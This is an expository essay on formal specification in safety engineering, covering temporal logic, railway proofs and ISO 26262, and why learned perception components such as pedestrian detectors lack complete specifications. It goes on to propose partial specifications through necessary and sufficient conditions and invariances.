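# Formal specification of required and forbidden behaviour for learned perception components

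## Required and forbidden behaviour in conventional safety engineering

Formal specification means writing requirements in a mathematical language precise enough to prove whether a design meets them. Engineers use it mainly where a malfunction could kill people or destroy something very expensive, as in train control and spaceflight, and they specify both required and forbidden behaviour. Required behaviour is what a system must do in stated circumstances to prevent harm. For example, a train must brake before it reaches the end of the track it has permission to use. Forbidden behaviour is what a system must not do in stated circumstances because it would cause harm, such as opening a train's doors at speed. Both become hard to specify when the system depends on a learned perception component, which is software trained from examples, usually a neural network, that turns sensor data such as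 camera images into statements about the surroundings. Nobody programs the rules by which a network recognises a pedestrian or has a full written account of which images contain one. Conventional practice was developed for software that people write line by line, and nearly every step of it relies on that.

### From hazard to requirement

Conventional safety engineering starts with the harm a system could cause. NASA's *Software Safety Guidebook* (2004) defines a hazard as a potential risk situation that can lead or contribute to a mishap. Every hazard has at least one cause, such as a hardware defect, a software defect, an operator's mistake or an unexpected input. Every cause needs at least one control, which is a design feature or procedure that prevents the hazard, makes it less likely or reduces its effect. In a pressurised tank, for instance, software reads a sensor and closes a valve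 when the pressure passes a threshold. If the software fails to detect the rise or close the valve, a mechanical relief valve opens once the pressure becomes critical. The guidebook calls for two independent controls for the cause of a critical hazard and three for the cause of a catastrophic one. Each control must be verified by test, analysis, inspection or demonstration.

Analysts look for hazards in several passes. A preliminary hazard analysis covers the whole system early in the design. Once the developers have divided the system into subsystems, the analysts examine each subsystem, then the interfaces, then the whole system again. Fault tree analysis, a technique from the Minuteman missile programme of the 1960s, starts with a hazard and works down to the combinations of events that could cause it. Failure modes and effects analysis starts with the ways a single component can fail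 and works up to the hazards that might follow. Both techniques depend on the analyst's skill, and NASA warns that an inexperienced analyst may miss hazards or causes. A later proof cannot make up for such omissions, because it covers only the properties that someone wrote down.

Each hazard that remains after this process yields a requirement. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, calls the top-level requirements safety goals and assumes that engineers can specify the intended function completely. NASA's *Software Safety Analysis*, part of the agency's software engineering handbook, has analysts identify "must work" and "must not work" functions in the hazard reports. Its example is a spacecraft's solar array, which stays folded during ascent and unfolds once the fairing, the craft's protective shell, has come away. Deployment is a must-work function because it is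 a hazard if the flight software fails to start it, and also a must-not-work function because it is a hazard if the software deploys the array inadvertently. NASA notes that it is not uncommon for a function to be both.

Choosing the level at which to define a function takes some judgement. NASA's example is a spacecraft that could lose control of its attitude, the direction in which it points. "Maintain attitude control" is too high a level, because the analysis would have to cover guidance, thrusters and tank pressure, with all their different inputs and commands. "Operate the pressure relief valve" is too low, because it would need companion entries for injecting pressure, each with a must-work and a must-not-work version, all covering the same sensors and valves. "Maintain tank pressure" is about right. The rule of thumb is to define a function at the highest level that doesn't bring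 in many more sensors and effectors (the devices that act on the hardware).

### The solar array in temporal logic

English sentences about deployment leave room for argument about when and for how long. Temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic, leaves much less. Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*, survey its use for vehicles, aircraft and robots. The forbidden behaviour of the solar array comes out as

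G(deploy → separated)

and the required behaviour as

G(separated → F[0,T] deploy).

The two words are propositions, true or false at each moment. "Separated" is true once the fairing has come away, and "deploy" is true once the array begins to unfold. The arrow means "if ... then", and an arrow statement is false only when its left side is true and its right side is false. G ("globally") means that what follows holds at every moment of the run. F ("finally") means that what follows holds now or at some later moment, and the bracket [0,T] limits the wait to T units of time. (Many authors write □ for G and ◇ for F.) So the first formula forbids the array from unfolding, or being unfolded, while the fairing is still on. The second requires the array to begin unfolding within T of the fairing's separation.

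Both propositions have to stand for lasting states. The second formula is an instance of what Sogokon and colleagues call the response pattern, and it applies at every moment when its left side is true. After separation, the left side stays true for the rest of the mission, so if "deploy" stood for the momentary command, the spacecraft would have to keep issuing that command every T seconds.

The numbers and terms in the formulas must be defined precisely before they can be used in a proof. In NASA's example, the flight software starts the deployment sequence 30 seconds after it detects separation, so T has to be somewhat more than 30 seconds. "Deploy" has to mean that the array moves. If it meant only that the motors have power, a harmless checkout at the launch site would violate the first formula, because a test conductor deliberately powers the motor controllers there, with restraint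 pins on the array and an exclusion zone around it.

### Safety, liveness and deadlines

Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, split the properties one might prove about a program into two kinds. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. Sogokon and colleagues point out that industrial safety specifications often include requirements to eventually reach some state, which are liveness properties in Lamport's sense.

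Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the split exact. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of executions; a program has the property if all its executions belong to the set. Write σ for an execution, σᵢ for its first i states, and β for any infinite continuation. Then P is a safety property if

σ ∉ P implies that, for some i and every β, σᵢβ ∉ P.

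If P is a safety property, any execution that violates P does so at an identifiable point, after which no continuation can satisfy P. P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states α has some continuation β with αβ ∈ P, so nothing that happens in a finite time rules out satisfying P later. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property of single executions is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

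The prohibition on early deployment is a safety property because no later event can undo the array's opening inside the fairing. No finite run can refute the deployment requirement without its deadline, G(separated → F deploy), because an array that has stayed folded for ten years might still open the next day. No test can therefore show a violation. Adding the deadline makes the requirement a safety property, because if the array is still folded after time T has passed since separation, no continuation of the run can repair the violation. A test can then refute the requirement, and a monitor can check it during flight. However, someone has to choose T and account for every delay between the fairing's departure and the motor's first turn.

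The specification must still state the requirement to deploy separately from the prohibitions. A flight computer that never issues a command satisfies G(deploy → separated) on every run, because the implication holds whenever "deploy" is false. It also satisfies every other prohibition on its own acts. Alpern and Schneider point out more generally that a safety property can never require that something eventually happen; the deadline avoids this limit only because the clock advances whatever the computer does. Under NASA's *Software Safety-Critical Requirements*, software safety requirements must cover "both action (must work) and inaction (must not work)".

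A prohibition on an outcome can contain a required behaviour with a deadline. For example, a train can satisfy "never hit the train ahead" by staying in the depot, but once it is moving at speed, it has to brake in time. Much of the work of specification is identifying such requirements.

### Proving a design against its specification

According to NASA's guidebook, writing a formal specification often catches many errors even without a proof, including undocumented assumptions, conflicting requirements and missing provision for abnormal conditions. Any later proof needs a statement of what each piece of software assumes and what it guarantees.

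For a single routine, that statement consists of a precondition, which must be true when the routine starts, and a postcondition, which must be true when it ends. A routine that closes the power switches of the solar array might have the precondition "the fairing has separated and the vehicle is in its deployment-preparation state" and the postcondition "both switches are closed". Whoever calls the routine is responsible for the precondition and whoever wrote it is responsible for the postcondition, so engineers can check a large program one part at a time. In a later account, Lamport traces his two kinds of property to Robert Floyd's 1967 work on such programs. Floyd proved partial correctness, which means that a program started with its precondition true can end only with its postcondition true, and termination, which means that the program does end. Partial correctness is a safety property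 and termination is a liveness property. Lamport needed the broader notions because he was interested in programs with several processes running at once, few of which were supposed to end.

Model checking proves temporal properties by exhaustive search. The engineer describes the system as a set of states with transitions between them and writes the property in temporal logic, and an algorithm searches the model to check whether the property holds. If it fails, the tool can usually print a sequence of states that violates it. For the solar array, that might be a path on which the flight computer restarts during ascent and comes back up with the motors powered, a case that NASA's analysts also send for testing. Realistic models often have too many states to search with the available memory or time, since thirty independent yes-or-no variables already give more than a billion combinations.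 The usual remedies listed in NASA's guidebook are to build only the part of the state space that matters to the property, replace the system with a simpler abstraction, or represent whole sets of states by compact formulas.

Deductive proof replaces the search with an argument. In Lamport's worked example, a producer puts messages into a buffer that holds at most b of them, and a consumer takes them out. The producer must never write to a full buffer, nor the consumer read from an empty one, so the number of messages in the buffer, n, must always satisfy 0 ≤ n ≤ b. A statement that is true at every moment of every run is called an invariant. To prove an invariant, it is enough to show that it holds at the start and that no single step by either process can make it false. Even in this small example the proof needs care, because the producer puts its message into the buffer before updating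 a shared counter, so the buffer briefly holds one more message than the counters show. Lamport therefore attaches a separate assertion to each point in the program's flowchart and shows that neither process can falsify an assertion attached to the other. The proof covers every buffer size at once, whereas a model checker would normally check each size separately. Liveness requires a different argument, typically that some quantity decreases as the program runs and cannot decrease for ever.

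### Two metro lines

Railways have taken these methods furthest into routine use. RATP, which runs the Paris metro, first used them on a train-control system called SACEM. Bonvoisin (2017) reports in *25 years of formal methods at RATP* that on-site tests of SACEM had shown unsafe behaviour, and that a few software experts then attempted a formal proof without tools. The proof let them fix safety-related bugs that the tests had missed. RATP later funded the Atelier B toolkit and required its supplier, Matra Transport International, to use the B method for the automatic train protection of Line 14, the driverless line that opened in 1998.

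In the B method, developers start from an abstract formal specification and add detail in stages until the text is close enough to a program to be translated into code. Each stage generates proof obligations, small mathematical statements that, if true, guarantee that the more detailed version still meets the more abstract one. *Météor* (Behm, Benoit and colleagues, 1999) describes the Line 14 project, which produced more than 110,000 lines of B that became 86,000 lines of Ada. Software tools prove most obligations and people prove the rest. Mentre (2014) put the manual share at 3.3% to 8.1%, or 1,400 to 2,200 obligations, with none left unproved, in *Scalability of Formal Methods*, an exchange among practitioners about large B developments.

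Later testing and operation found no bugs in the proved Line 14 software, and ClearSy's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) reports that it still controls the trains after the line's recent extension. This record comes from the operator and from ClearSy, which distributes the proof tool, and both have an interest in the software's success. No one built a version without the proof for comparison, so it is hard to tell how much the proof contributed. The SACEM episode seems to be better evidence, because the proof and the tests covered the same software and the proof found what the tests had missed.

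The Line 14 proof established that the code meets its specification, but not that meeting the specification keeps trains from colliding. When New York City Transit installed new train control on Line 7, the Flushing line, it asked ClearSy whether a system that met its specification would prevent collisions. Line 7 trains are automated but not driverless. ClearSy (2013) lists three proved properties: trains cannot collide with each other, derail over an unlocked switch, or exceed the speed limit.

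In *New York Metro Flushing line System level formal verification*, Sabatier and Burdy (2013) describe a safety argument in which each train has a protection zone at every moment. The train lies entirely inside its zone and can stay there by braking. Every switch in the zone is locked, the zone contains no obstacle except the train itself, and no two zones overlap. If such zones exist at all times, collisions and derailments over unlocked switches are impossible, so the task is to define the zones and show that every event on the line preserves these conditions. The speed property is included partly because a train going too fast can derail on its own, and partly because the braking argument depends on it.

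The proof rests on assumptions about the design, external systems, and how trains and people behave. One is that the two axles with speed sensors never slip at the same time, which is plausible because one runs free and the other only brakes. Another is that braking on flat track never falls below a guaranteed minimum, even with the worst brake failures and the worst slip. The team recorded all the assumptions in plain English in a "book of assumptions", which Sabatier and Burdy regard as the project's main output. About half the effort went into working out the argument with the designers, a third into formal modelling and proof, and a sixth into writing and proofreading. The proof covered the detailed train control algorithms but not the program code or the relay circuits of the interlocking, the older equipment that sets signals and switches.

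Sabatier and Burdy use a small case to show why the assumptions deserve so much attention. In it, a dispatcher cancels a route that a train may already be approaching. The signal at the entrance turns red and, if a train is near, the interlocking waits for a fixed delay before it unlocks the switches. The safety requirement is that no train is ever on an unlocked route. Assume that a driver who can see the red signal stops in less time than the delay and in less distance than the stretch over which the signal is visible. Assume also that a train past the signal sets off a detector that keeps the route locked. A train not yet within sight of the signal when it turns red will then stop short of it. A train already within sight will stop before the delay runs out, either short of the signal, and so off the route, or past it, where the detector keeps the route locked.

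The reasoning is valid, but two of its assumptions are slightly false. The detector's range begins slightly beyond the signal, and the driver loses sight of the signal slightly before reaching it. If a train stops between those two points, the driver cannot see the red light and the detector does not register the train, so the switches can unlock in front of a driver who has no reason to remain stopped. The gap was found because someone had stated the assumption precisely enough to compare it with the position of real equipment.

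### What the practice presupposes

A proof of this kind lets us be as confident in its conclusions as we are in its assumptions. ClearSy's *Formal system validation* describes the assumptions, which concern the design, the material and the context, as conditions sufficient to guarantee the wanted properties. The proof applies to a real train or spacecraft only if several prerequisites are already met.

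The terms need definitions that leave no case unclear. Sabatier and Burdy's proofreading standard is that a notion is well defined if its interpretation would be beyond dispute in any real scenario. "The switch is locked" meets or nearly meets this standard, but ordinary rules of conduct often don't. Sogokon and colleagues describe an attempt to formalise German overtaking rules in which the researchers had to define "endangered" themselves because the law gives it no precise meaning. Another group wanted to verify an unmanned aircraft against the Rules of the Air, which run to about 15,000 words, and formalised three short passages.

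A safety proof also needs a true model of the environment. This is easier to provide for a metro, because trains stay on their rails and the operator controls who enters the tunnel. Even so, premises can be false. The spacecraft software in NASA's example detects separation using three wires that break when the fairing leaves, and it acts when two of them agree. (A rule for combining the signals that makes false deployment rarer can make missed deployment more likely.) The hazard report described the three wires as independent, but analysts who traced the wiring found that two of them passed through the same converter, where a single electrical fault could corrupt both readings. NASA concluded that either the design or the report had to change. In the cancelled-route example, perception itself is a premise, because the proof assumes without argument that the driver sees the red signal and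 stops.

Finally, someone has to be able to read the logic of the implementation. Lamport's method needs a flowchart whose points are meaningful enough that one can write beside each what should be true there. The B method traces every piece of code back to a clause of the specification. NASA's analysts could examine the deployment trigger because it consists of a few conditions: two wires broken, 30 seconds elapsed, and the vehicle in the right state. In each case, the person doing the proof relies on the programmer having had a reason for every step and on being able to work out what that reason was.

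## Why learned perception lacks a complete specification

Consider a neural network that takes images from a car's camera and signals when a pedestrian is in the way. Its required and forbidden behaviour are easy to put into words. It must report every pedestrian in the vehicle's path, and it must not report one where there is none. In temporal logic these become

G(in_path → F[0,T] report)

and

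G(report → in_path).

"In_path" is true while a pedestrian is in the vehicle's path, and "report" is true while the detector reports one. A missed detection violates the first formula, the requirement, and a phantom detection violates the second, the prohibition. Both are needed because, as with the solar array, doing nothing satisfies the prohibition, and reporting a pedestrian in every frame satisfies the requirement. The formulas still need some routine repairs. For example, the second counts a report as a phantom if it lasts one frame after the pedestrian has stepped back onto the kerb, so a usable version would allow a short delay there too.

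The detector's input is an array of pixel values, so a proof about the detector has to start from a definition of "in_path" that states which arrays show a pedestrian in the vehicle's path. Nobody has such a definition. In the solar array example, engineers could tie "separated" to the state of three wires that they had installed for the purpose, but nothing comparable identifies the images that contain pedestrians. Listing those images is also impractical, because there are 256^1,000,000 possible one-megapixel greyscale images with 256 brightness levels, a number with about 2.4 million digits.

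### The missing step in the V-model

ISO 26262 organises development as a V. Each level on the left side refines the one above, from safety goals through system and software requirements to an architecture and then code. Tests on the right side check each level against the corresponding specification. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, explain that the standard assumes engineers have specified each component's behaviour completely because the safety argument has to trace what the code does back through the design and the requirements to a hazard. If the specification doesn't cover some inputs, the code's behaviour on those inputs can't be checked against it, and the trace is incomplete.

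Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues, from the testing company TÜV SÜD and the car-parts supplier Bosch, argued in 2012 that many driver assistance systems cannot meet this assumption. Their paper, *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems*, concentrates on the knowledge engineers use to get from one level of the V to the next. For antilock brakes, that knowledge is the physics of the car, which is complete enough to show that a design has no unsafe behaviour. For airbags, it is cruder. An airbag is required to open in an accident and forbidden to open otherwise, and engineers commonly translate "accident" into an acceleration above some threshold. In a case that Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided in 2009, a pothole produced that acceleration, the airbag opened, and an accident followed.

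Engineers had an imperfect translation of the airbag's safety goal into software requirements before the system was built, so they could study in advance where it would fail. Object recognition has no such translation. Developers collect samples, choose a general-purpose function with adjustable parameters, and tune the parameters until the results are good. The safety goal and the tuned function are both specific to one application, but the software requirements between them describe only a general-purpose learner. Tests against those requirements can show that each artificial neuron works as specified, but they provide no evidence that the trained network avoids the hazard.

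The same paper's radar example makes the problem look worse. An emergency brake should trigger only when a collision with another vehicle is unavoidable, but the radar may mistake a drinks can or a gully cover for a car. A better sensor might prevent those two errors, but developers test such systems with dummy cars, built to look like real vehicles to the sensor but do no damage when hit. If a dummy and a real car produce the same sensor data, no function of that data can give the right answer for both.

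A programmer writing a pedestrian detector by hand would also lack a complete definition of a pedestrian, which is one reason developers turned to training from examples. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) propose that engineers should program a component if they can completely specify its safety requirement, and consider machine learning only if they can't. Under that rule, every learned component in a car would lack a complete specification.

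### Defining a pedestrian

Salay and Czarnecki also tried to write the definition down. Their formula for an image I is

A pedestrian could be specified as Ped1(I) ≡ Object(I) ∧ ∃ l, l′, t, a, a′, h ∈ I · Leg(l) ∧ Leg(l′) ∧ Torso(t) ∧ Arm(a) ∧ Arm(a′) ∧ Head(h) ∧ Connected(l, l′, t, a, a′) ∧ l ≠ l′ ∧ a ≠ a′. Under this definition, an image I shows a pedestrian exactly when it shows an object with a head, a torso, two different legs and two different arms, and the legs, torso and arms are connected. This specification is incomplete because it excludes pedestrians with a missing or hidden arm or leg, and it doesn't define how to recognise a leg, torso, arm or head from pixels.

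The sign ∧ means "and", and ∃ means "there exist". The formula holds if the image shows an object and contains two different legs, a torso, two different arms and a head, with the legs, torso and arms connected. It is meant only as a sufficient condition, since a person in a wheelchair may not satisfy it.

The formula omits the English version's requirements that the posture be standing and the head be joined to the rest of the body. As printed, it accepts an image in which the head lies some distance from the body. Formal specification is good at exposing this kind of error, because anyone who knows the notation can spot it and add h to the list of connected parts.

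The other difficulty is much harder to repair. To determine whether a pixel array satisfies Ped1, we need to know which groups of pixels satisfy "Leg", and "Leg" has no definition over pixels either. We could define a leg as a thigh, a shin and a foot, suitably joined, but then we would need to define those. Each step replaces one thing that people recognise by sight with several others, and no step gives a definition over brightness values. A shop-window mannequin satisfies Ped1 if plastic legs count as legs, but the formula does not specify whether they do. The formula specifies precisely how its terms combine, but does not define them over the data the component receives. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem, after a closely related problem in cognitive science about how symbols get their meaning.

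It is unclear whether perception can be completely specified. The 2017 paper says only that it "may be" inherently unspecifiable, citing psychological research which suggests that rules only partly capture categories such as "pedestrian" and that people also need examples. This research concerns human categories and doesn't prove that no adequate definition over images exists, but nobody seems to have produced one since. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) still describes "pedestrian" as inherently unspecifiable. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) credits recent vision-language models with substantial progress in turning images into descriptions of objects and their relations, but reports that the link between observations and concepts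 is often incomplete in open environments. A model that recognises legs more reliably is useful, but it doesn't provide the definition of "leg" that a proof would need.

Engineers can sometimes avoid a term that is hard to specify by using a broader one. Salay and Czarnecki compare "detect all pedestrians within 10 meters" with "detect obstacles within 10 meters". They think engineers could specify the second precisely and program it using laser and radar sensors. The second requirement is also stronger, because a system that detects every obstacle detects every pedestrian. It could therefore serve for a car that only has to avoid pedestrians, but a car that must hit one of two obstacles would still need to know which is the person.

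This works better for required behaviour than for forbidden behaviour. A car that brakes for every obstacle also brakes for a drinks can, and unnecessary braking is a hazard on a busy road. Ruling that out requires specifying which obstacles matter, which brings back much of the original difficulty.

### Training data as a specification

A developer might argue that the training set is the specification, because each labelled image records a correct answer and the labels together show what "pedestrian" means. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) reports the common view that perception can be fully specified only in this sense.

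A training set consists of N pairs of an image and a label, (I₁, O₁) to (I_N, O_N). If we read it as a specification of the detector F, it requires F(Iᵢ) = Oᵢ for each of the N images and nothing for any other image. Two detectors that label every training image correctly both satisfy it, even if they disagree on all other images. Salay and Czarnecki point out that an ordinary specification is valuable for safety because it covers a potentially infinite set of cases. Spanfelner and colleagues observe that even thousands of hours of classified driving video cover only a very small part of all possible driving situations.

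A network usually generalises beyond its training examples, but safety then depends on how it generalises, which the training set does not determine. In one of Spanfelner and colleagues' illustrations, a straight line fits the available samples well although the true relation is a sine wave. No slope and intercept can make the line follow the wave, and the developer can't tell this from the samples alone. Training can't serve as verification either, because it adjusts the network to match the examples as far as the model and the algorithm allow. A good match therefore mostly confirms that the training worked.

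The sample may also differ from what the car will meet, either from the start or because conditions change over the years. Even a representative sample will contain few of the most dangerous situations, because they are rare. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of pedestrians on a motorway, whom designers could overlook because they are not allowed there. A network trained on almost no such cases could miss these pedestrians and still score very well on average.

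Finally, the people who label the data have no definition to work from. Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and agreed with their own earlier labels only 81% of the time on average. Web pages are probably harder to categorise than pedestrians, so this figure shouldn't be applied to road images. But the experiment shows that labelling can reproduce the vagueness of a concept instead of resolving it.

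Engineers in the industry seem to work around the missing specification. One engineer interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) said precise specifications for every function of an automated driving system were quite hard to have. The engineer's team had high-level metrics for safety, performance and comfort, which the engineer described as very different from a traditional specification.

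### How much of ISO 26262 still applies

Salay and Czarnecki estimated what the missing specification costs. Part 6 of ISO 26262, which covers software, lists 83 methods, and the standard recommends each of them more or less strongly depending on the risk. There are four risk levels, from A (lowest) to D (highest). For each level a, Salay and Czarnecki computed

S(a) = Σ C(m) · R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a),

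where both sums run over the methods m of one type, either verification or testing. C(m) is 1 if the method is still applicable under the condition in question and 0 if it isn't. R(m, a) is 1 if the standard recommends the method at level a and 2 if it highly recommends it. Suppose a level had one highly recommended method that still applied and two recommended methods that didn't. Its score would be 2/4, or 0.5. The published figures are averages over the four levels, which differ very little.

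| Condition | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, readable implementation | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Specification, unreadable implementation | 0.26 | 0.97 |

Without a specification, about half of the testing methods and half of the verification methods, by weight, are unusable. An unreadable implementation hardly affects testing, because most tests only compare inputs with outputs. But it rules out about three quarters of verification, since inspections and walkthroughs require someone to follow the logic. Even without a specification, a reviewer could notice bad reasoning in a readable pedestrian classifier, because everyone is an expert at recognising pedestrians.

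A neural pedestrian detector has neither a complete specification nor a readable implementation. Salay and Czarnecki give no score for that combination, but the score can be at most 0.26 for verification and 0.52 for testing, because a method that is inapplicable when one of the two is missing can't become applicable when the other is missing too.

These numbers show what share of the standard's methods remains usable, based on two researchers' judgement of each method. They don't measure how much safety is lost, since one good test may do more for safety than several coding rules. In their earlier paper with Queiroz, which covered only the 34 techniques for individual software units, about 40% did not apply to learned components at all. One of these was the rule against using a variable name for more than one purpose, which matters little here because learned components have no variable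 names.

### Can perception be formalised at all?

The most pessimistic view is that the specifications of perception systems are unbounded and "not amenable to formalization of constraints that can be proved". This is the conclusion of *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020), the technical notes from TIGARS, a British and Japanese project on autonomous vehicle safety. Khlaaf and Ryan, who wrote the note on formal verification, repeat it in *Verification of the learned model*, practical guidance published by the University of York.

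Khlaaf and Ryan argue, in part, that formal methods are used to infer what software does from its design and source code, but a neural network's design determines only how it learns, not what it learns. They also consider local robustness, the main property that researchers had proved about image classifiers. It means that small changes to a given input do not change the output, and it can be written over pixels without defining "pedestrian". They object that nobody can list in advance all the images around which it should hold, and that numerical distance between images is a poor guide to what people see as similar. An attacker could also cover up a stop sign instead of making small changes to its image.

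The TIGARS notes discuss proofs of local robustness, so the project's position is better read as a claim that the provable properties of a vision network aren't the ones safety depends on, rather than that no formal property is provable. Even this claim is stronger than the grounding problem supports, because the lack of a complete definition of "pedestrian" doesn't imply that no useful constraint on a detector can be stated formally. The project is more cautious in its recommendations, where it says that vision systems "may be intrinsically unverifiable" against the properties of interest and that suitable properties could be formulated for other learned components, such as route planners.

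Some neural networks do have specifications that engineers can write directly. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, verified networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. There are 45 networks, and each takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, the angle at which it lies, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five possible advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the lowest score marks the best one. If θ is the angle to the other aircraft and ε is a small angle, a simplified forbidden behaviour is

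|θ| ≤ ε → advisory ≠ "clear of conflict".

The network must never advise that all is clear when another aircraft is directly ahead. Katz and colleagues proved two versions of this property, each for all 42 networks it applied to. They also proved that one network has a required behaviour, advising a strong right turn when the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left.

One property required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The solver found violations in 35 networks, but the behaviour turned out to be acceptable because the networks are biased towards repeating their previous advisory. People could see that the specification was at fault because every term in it had a clear meaning. Another violation was a genuine error, which the team planned to correct by retraining.

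These networks are learned and hard to read, just like a pedestrian detector, but their inputs are already physical quantities with agreed meanings. Khlaaf and Ryan add that a complete specification already existed, a lookup table of more than two gigabytes that the networks were meant to replace to save memory. The proofs also take the five inputs as given. If a camera had to find the other aircraft, the proofs by Katz and colleagues would not cover the step from pixels to distance and angle.

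### Four responses

Engineers have responded to the missing specification in several ways. Salay and Czarnecki still specify the component formally, but only in part, using constraints that every input and output must satisfy without fixing the correct output for every input. Seshia (2021), in *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems*, starts with requirements for the whole vehicle, such as that a car always stay more than a distance Δ from other objects. This requirement doesn't refer to a neural network's inputs or outputs, but engineers can derive from it what perception must deliver.

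Spanfelner and colleagues accept that perception will sometimes be wrong and ask for statistical evidence that dangerous errors are rare enough. This evidence can form part of a safety case, a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The remaining approach applies the proof to a guard rather than to perception. The guard is a simpler component that checks the system as it runs and takes over when the system is about to break a safety condition. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend considering such guards, and Zheng and colleagues build their proposed architecture around one.

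## The case for partial specifications of the component

Salay and Czarnecki accept that nobody can write down which images show a pedestrian. They argue that engineers can still write a partial specification, a set of formal constraints that every correct detector satisfies, and that it is useful even though some incorrect detectors satisfy it too. Unlike a training set, a partial specification can cover, in a single line, situations that nobody has photographed.

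One proposed amendment to ISO 26262 would have developers write the strongest partial specification they can, the one that leaves the least for the network to learn from examples. Developers would also write requirements for the data set and check that the specification and the data together cover the component's range of inputs.

The general form is the precondition and postcondition of ordinary programs. For a component F,

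pre(I) → post(I, F(I))

must hold for every input I. For a pedestrian detector, the precondition might be that it is daylight and the lens is clean. A complete specification allows exactly one output for each input that meets the precondition. A partial one allows at least one and sometimes several, so for some images a yes-or-no detector can give either answer without violating it.

### Sufficient and necessary conditions

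For a yes-or-no detector, a sufficient condition C has the form

C(I) → F(I) = yes.

It yields required outputs, because the detector must report a pedestrian in every image that meets the condition. Ped1, the formula about a head, a torso, two arms and two legs, is an example. A necessary condition has the form

F(I) = yes → C(I).

A necessary condition for being a pedestrian yields forbidden outputs, because the detector must not report a pedestrian in an image that fails the condition. Salay and Czarnecki give the example that a pedestrian is less than 8 feet (2.4 metres) tall. A phantom detection can violate a necessary condition, and a missed detection can violate a sufficient one.

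With one sufficient and one necessary condition, a detector must answer "yes" for every image that satisfies the sufficient condition and "no" for every image that fails the necessary one. The specification leaves the answer open for all other images. With Ped1 and the height limit, this open set is very large and includes images of people in wheelchairs, dogs and postboxes, so a detector could miss every wheelchair user and report every postbox without violating either condition. Each further condition makes the open set smaller.

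Neither example is strictly true, and Salay and Czarnecki claim only that they are very likely to hold. A mannequin may satisfy Ped1, and a performer on stilts may be taller than 8 feet. A false sufficient condition makes the detector report something that isn't a person, which may cause needless braking, whereas a false necessary condition forbids it to report someone who is there. It therefore seems sensible to demand more confidence in a necessary condition before enforcing it.

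To apply either condition, a program must also be able to evaluate it on sensor data, which is the grounding problem again. Height is easier to evaluate than legs because a laser scanner can measure it.

### Invariance and equivariance

An invariant is a change to the input that should leave the output alone. If g is the change, then for every image I,

F(g(I)) = F(I).

Salay and Czarnecki suggest changes in position, snow, lighting, season and clutter. An equivariant is more general: a change g in the input should produce a corresponding change g′ in the output, so that

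F(g(I)) = g′(F(I)).

If a detector draws boxes around pedestrians, moving the image content ten pixels to the right should move every box ten pixels to the right.

Both formulas are attractive because they don't mention pedestrians. A programmer can write g as a few lines of image processing, run the detector on both versions of the image and compare the answers, without knowing which answer is correct.

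However, an invariant can easily be much too strong. In Salay and Czarnecki's example, g moves the content of an image one pixel to the right. Suppose g fills the empty column on the left with black. After 1,000 applications, an image 1,000 pixels wide is entirely black. If every step preserves the detector's answer, the detector must give every image the same answer as a black one, so only detectors that ignore their input satisfy this invariant exactly.

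We can repair the invariant by adding a precondition, such as that any pedestrian stays fully in view, but this brings back the word "pedestrian", which the invariant was supposed to avoid. Snow raises the same problem, because a little more snow rarely matters but enough of it hides the street, and only a person can judge how much is too much.

Some useful knowledge fits these forms less neatly. A rule about context might require a pedestrian to be within a certain distance of the road and not behind a shop window. An outline might describe shapes that any pedestrian has to fit. Developers may also know how pedestrians' heights are distributed, which can reveal that a thousand reports look suspicious when taken together, even though it can't show that any single report is wrong.

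### From training to operation

Developers can use the same constraint at several stages.

| Constraint | Data and training | Verification | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient condition | Generate positive examples that satisfy it | Look for an image that satisfies it but gets "no" | Signal a fault if it holds and the detector answers "no" |
| Necessary condition | Generate negative examples that fail it | Look for an image that fails it but gets "yes" | Signal a fault if it fails and the detector answers "yes" |
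| Invariant or equivariant | Turn labelled images into new ones, for instance by adding snow | Look for an image where the two sides of the equation differ | Compare the outputs for the original and the changed image |

During training, developers can add a penalty for violations to the loss function, the quantity that training reduces. This makes violations rarer but does not rule them out. Salay and Czarnecki prefer a type of model that has the property built in, where one exists. Convolutional networks, for example, apply the same filters at every position in an image, so they respond in much the same way to an object wherever it appears.

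In operation, a monitor can check the precondition too. If the precondition fails, the system can treat the output as unreliable, even though the right answer is unknown. Salay and Czarnecki also describe a "gated" design, in which a hand-written program checks the conditions first. It returns "yes" if the sufficient condition holds and "no" if the necessary condition fails, and passes only the remaining images to the network.

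A partial specification also makes some ISO 26262 methods usable that are unusable with no specification at all. Requirements-based tests, plausibility checks and external monitoring all need something to compare the component's output with. Salay and Czarnecki count these methods as applicable again, but only for the behaviour that the partial specification covers.

### Properties that compare several runs

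Alpern and Schneider's safety properties are sets of single executions, so one bad run is enough to refute them, but refuting an invariant takes two runs that disagree. A k-safety property is one that k runs together can refute. *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (Christakis, Eniser and colleagues, 2022) presents Nomos, a language for writing such properties. A Nomos specification has a precondition that relates the inputs, Python code that runs the model, and a postcondition that relates the outputs.

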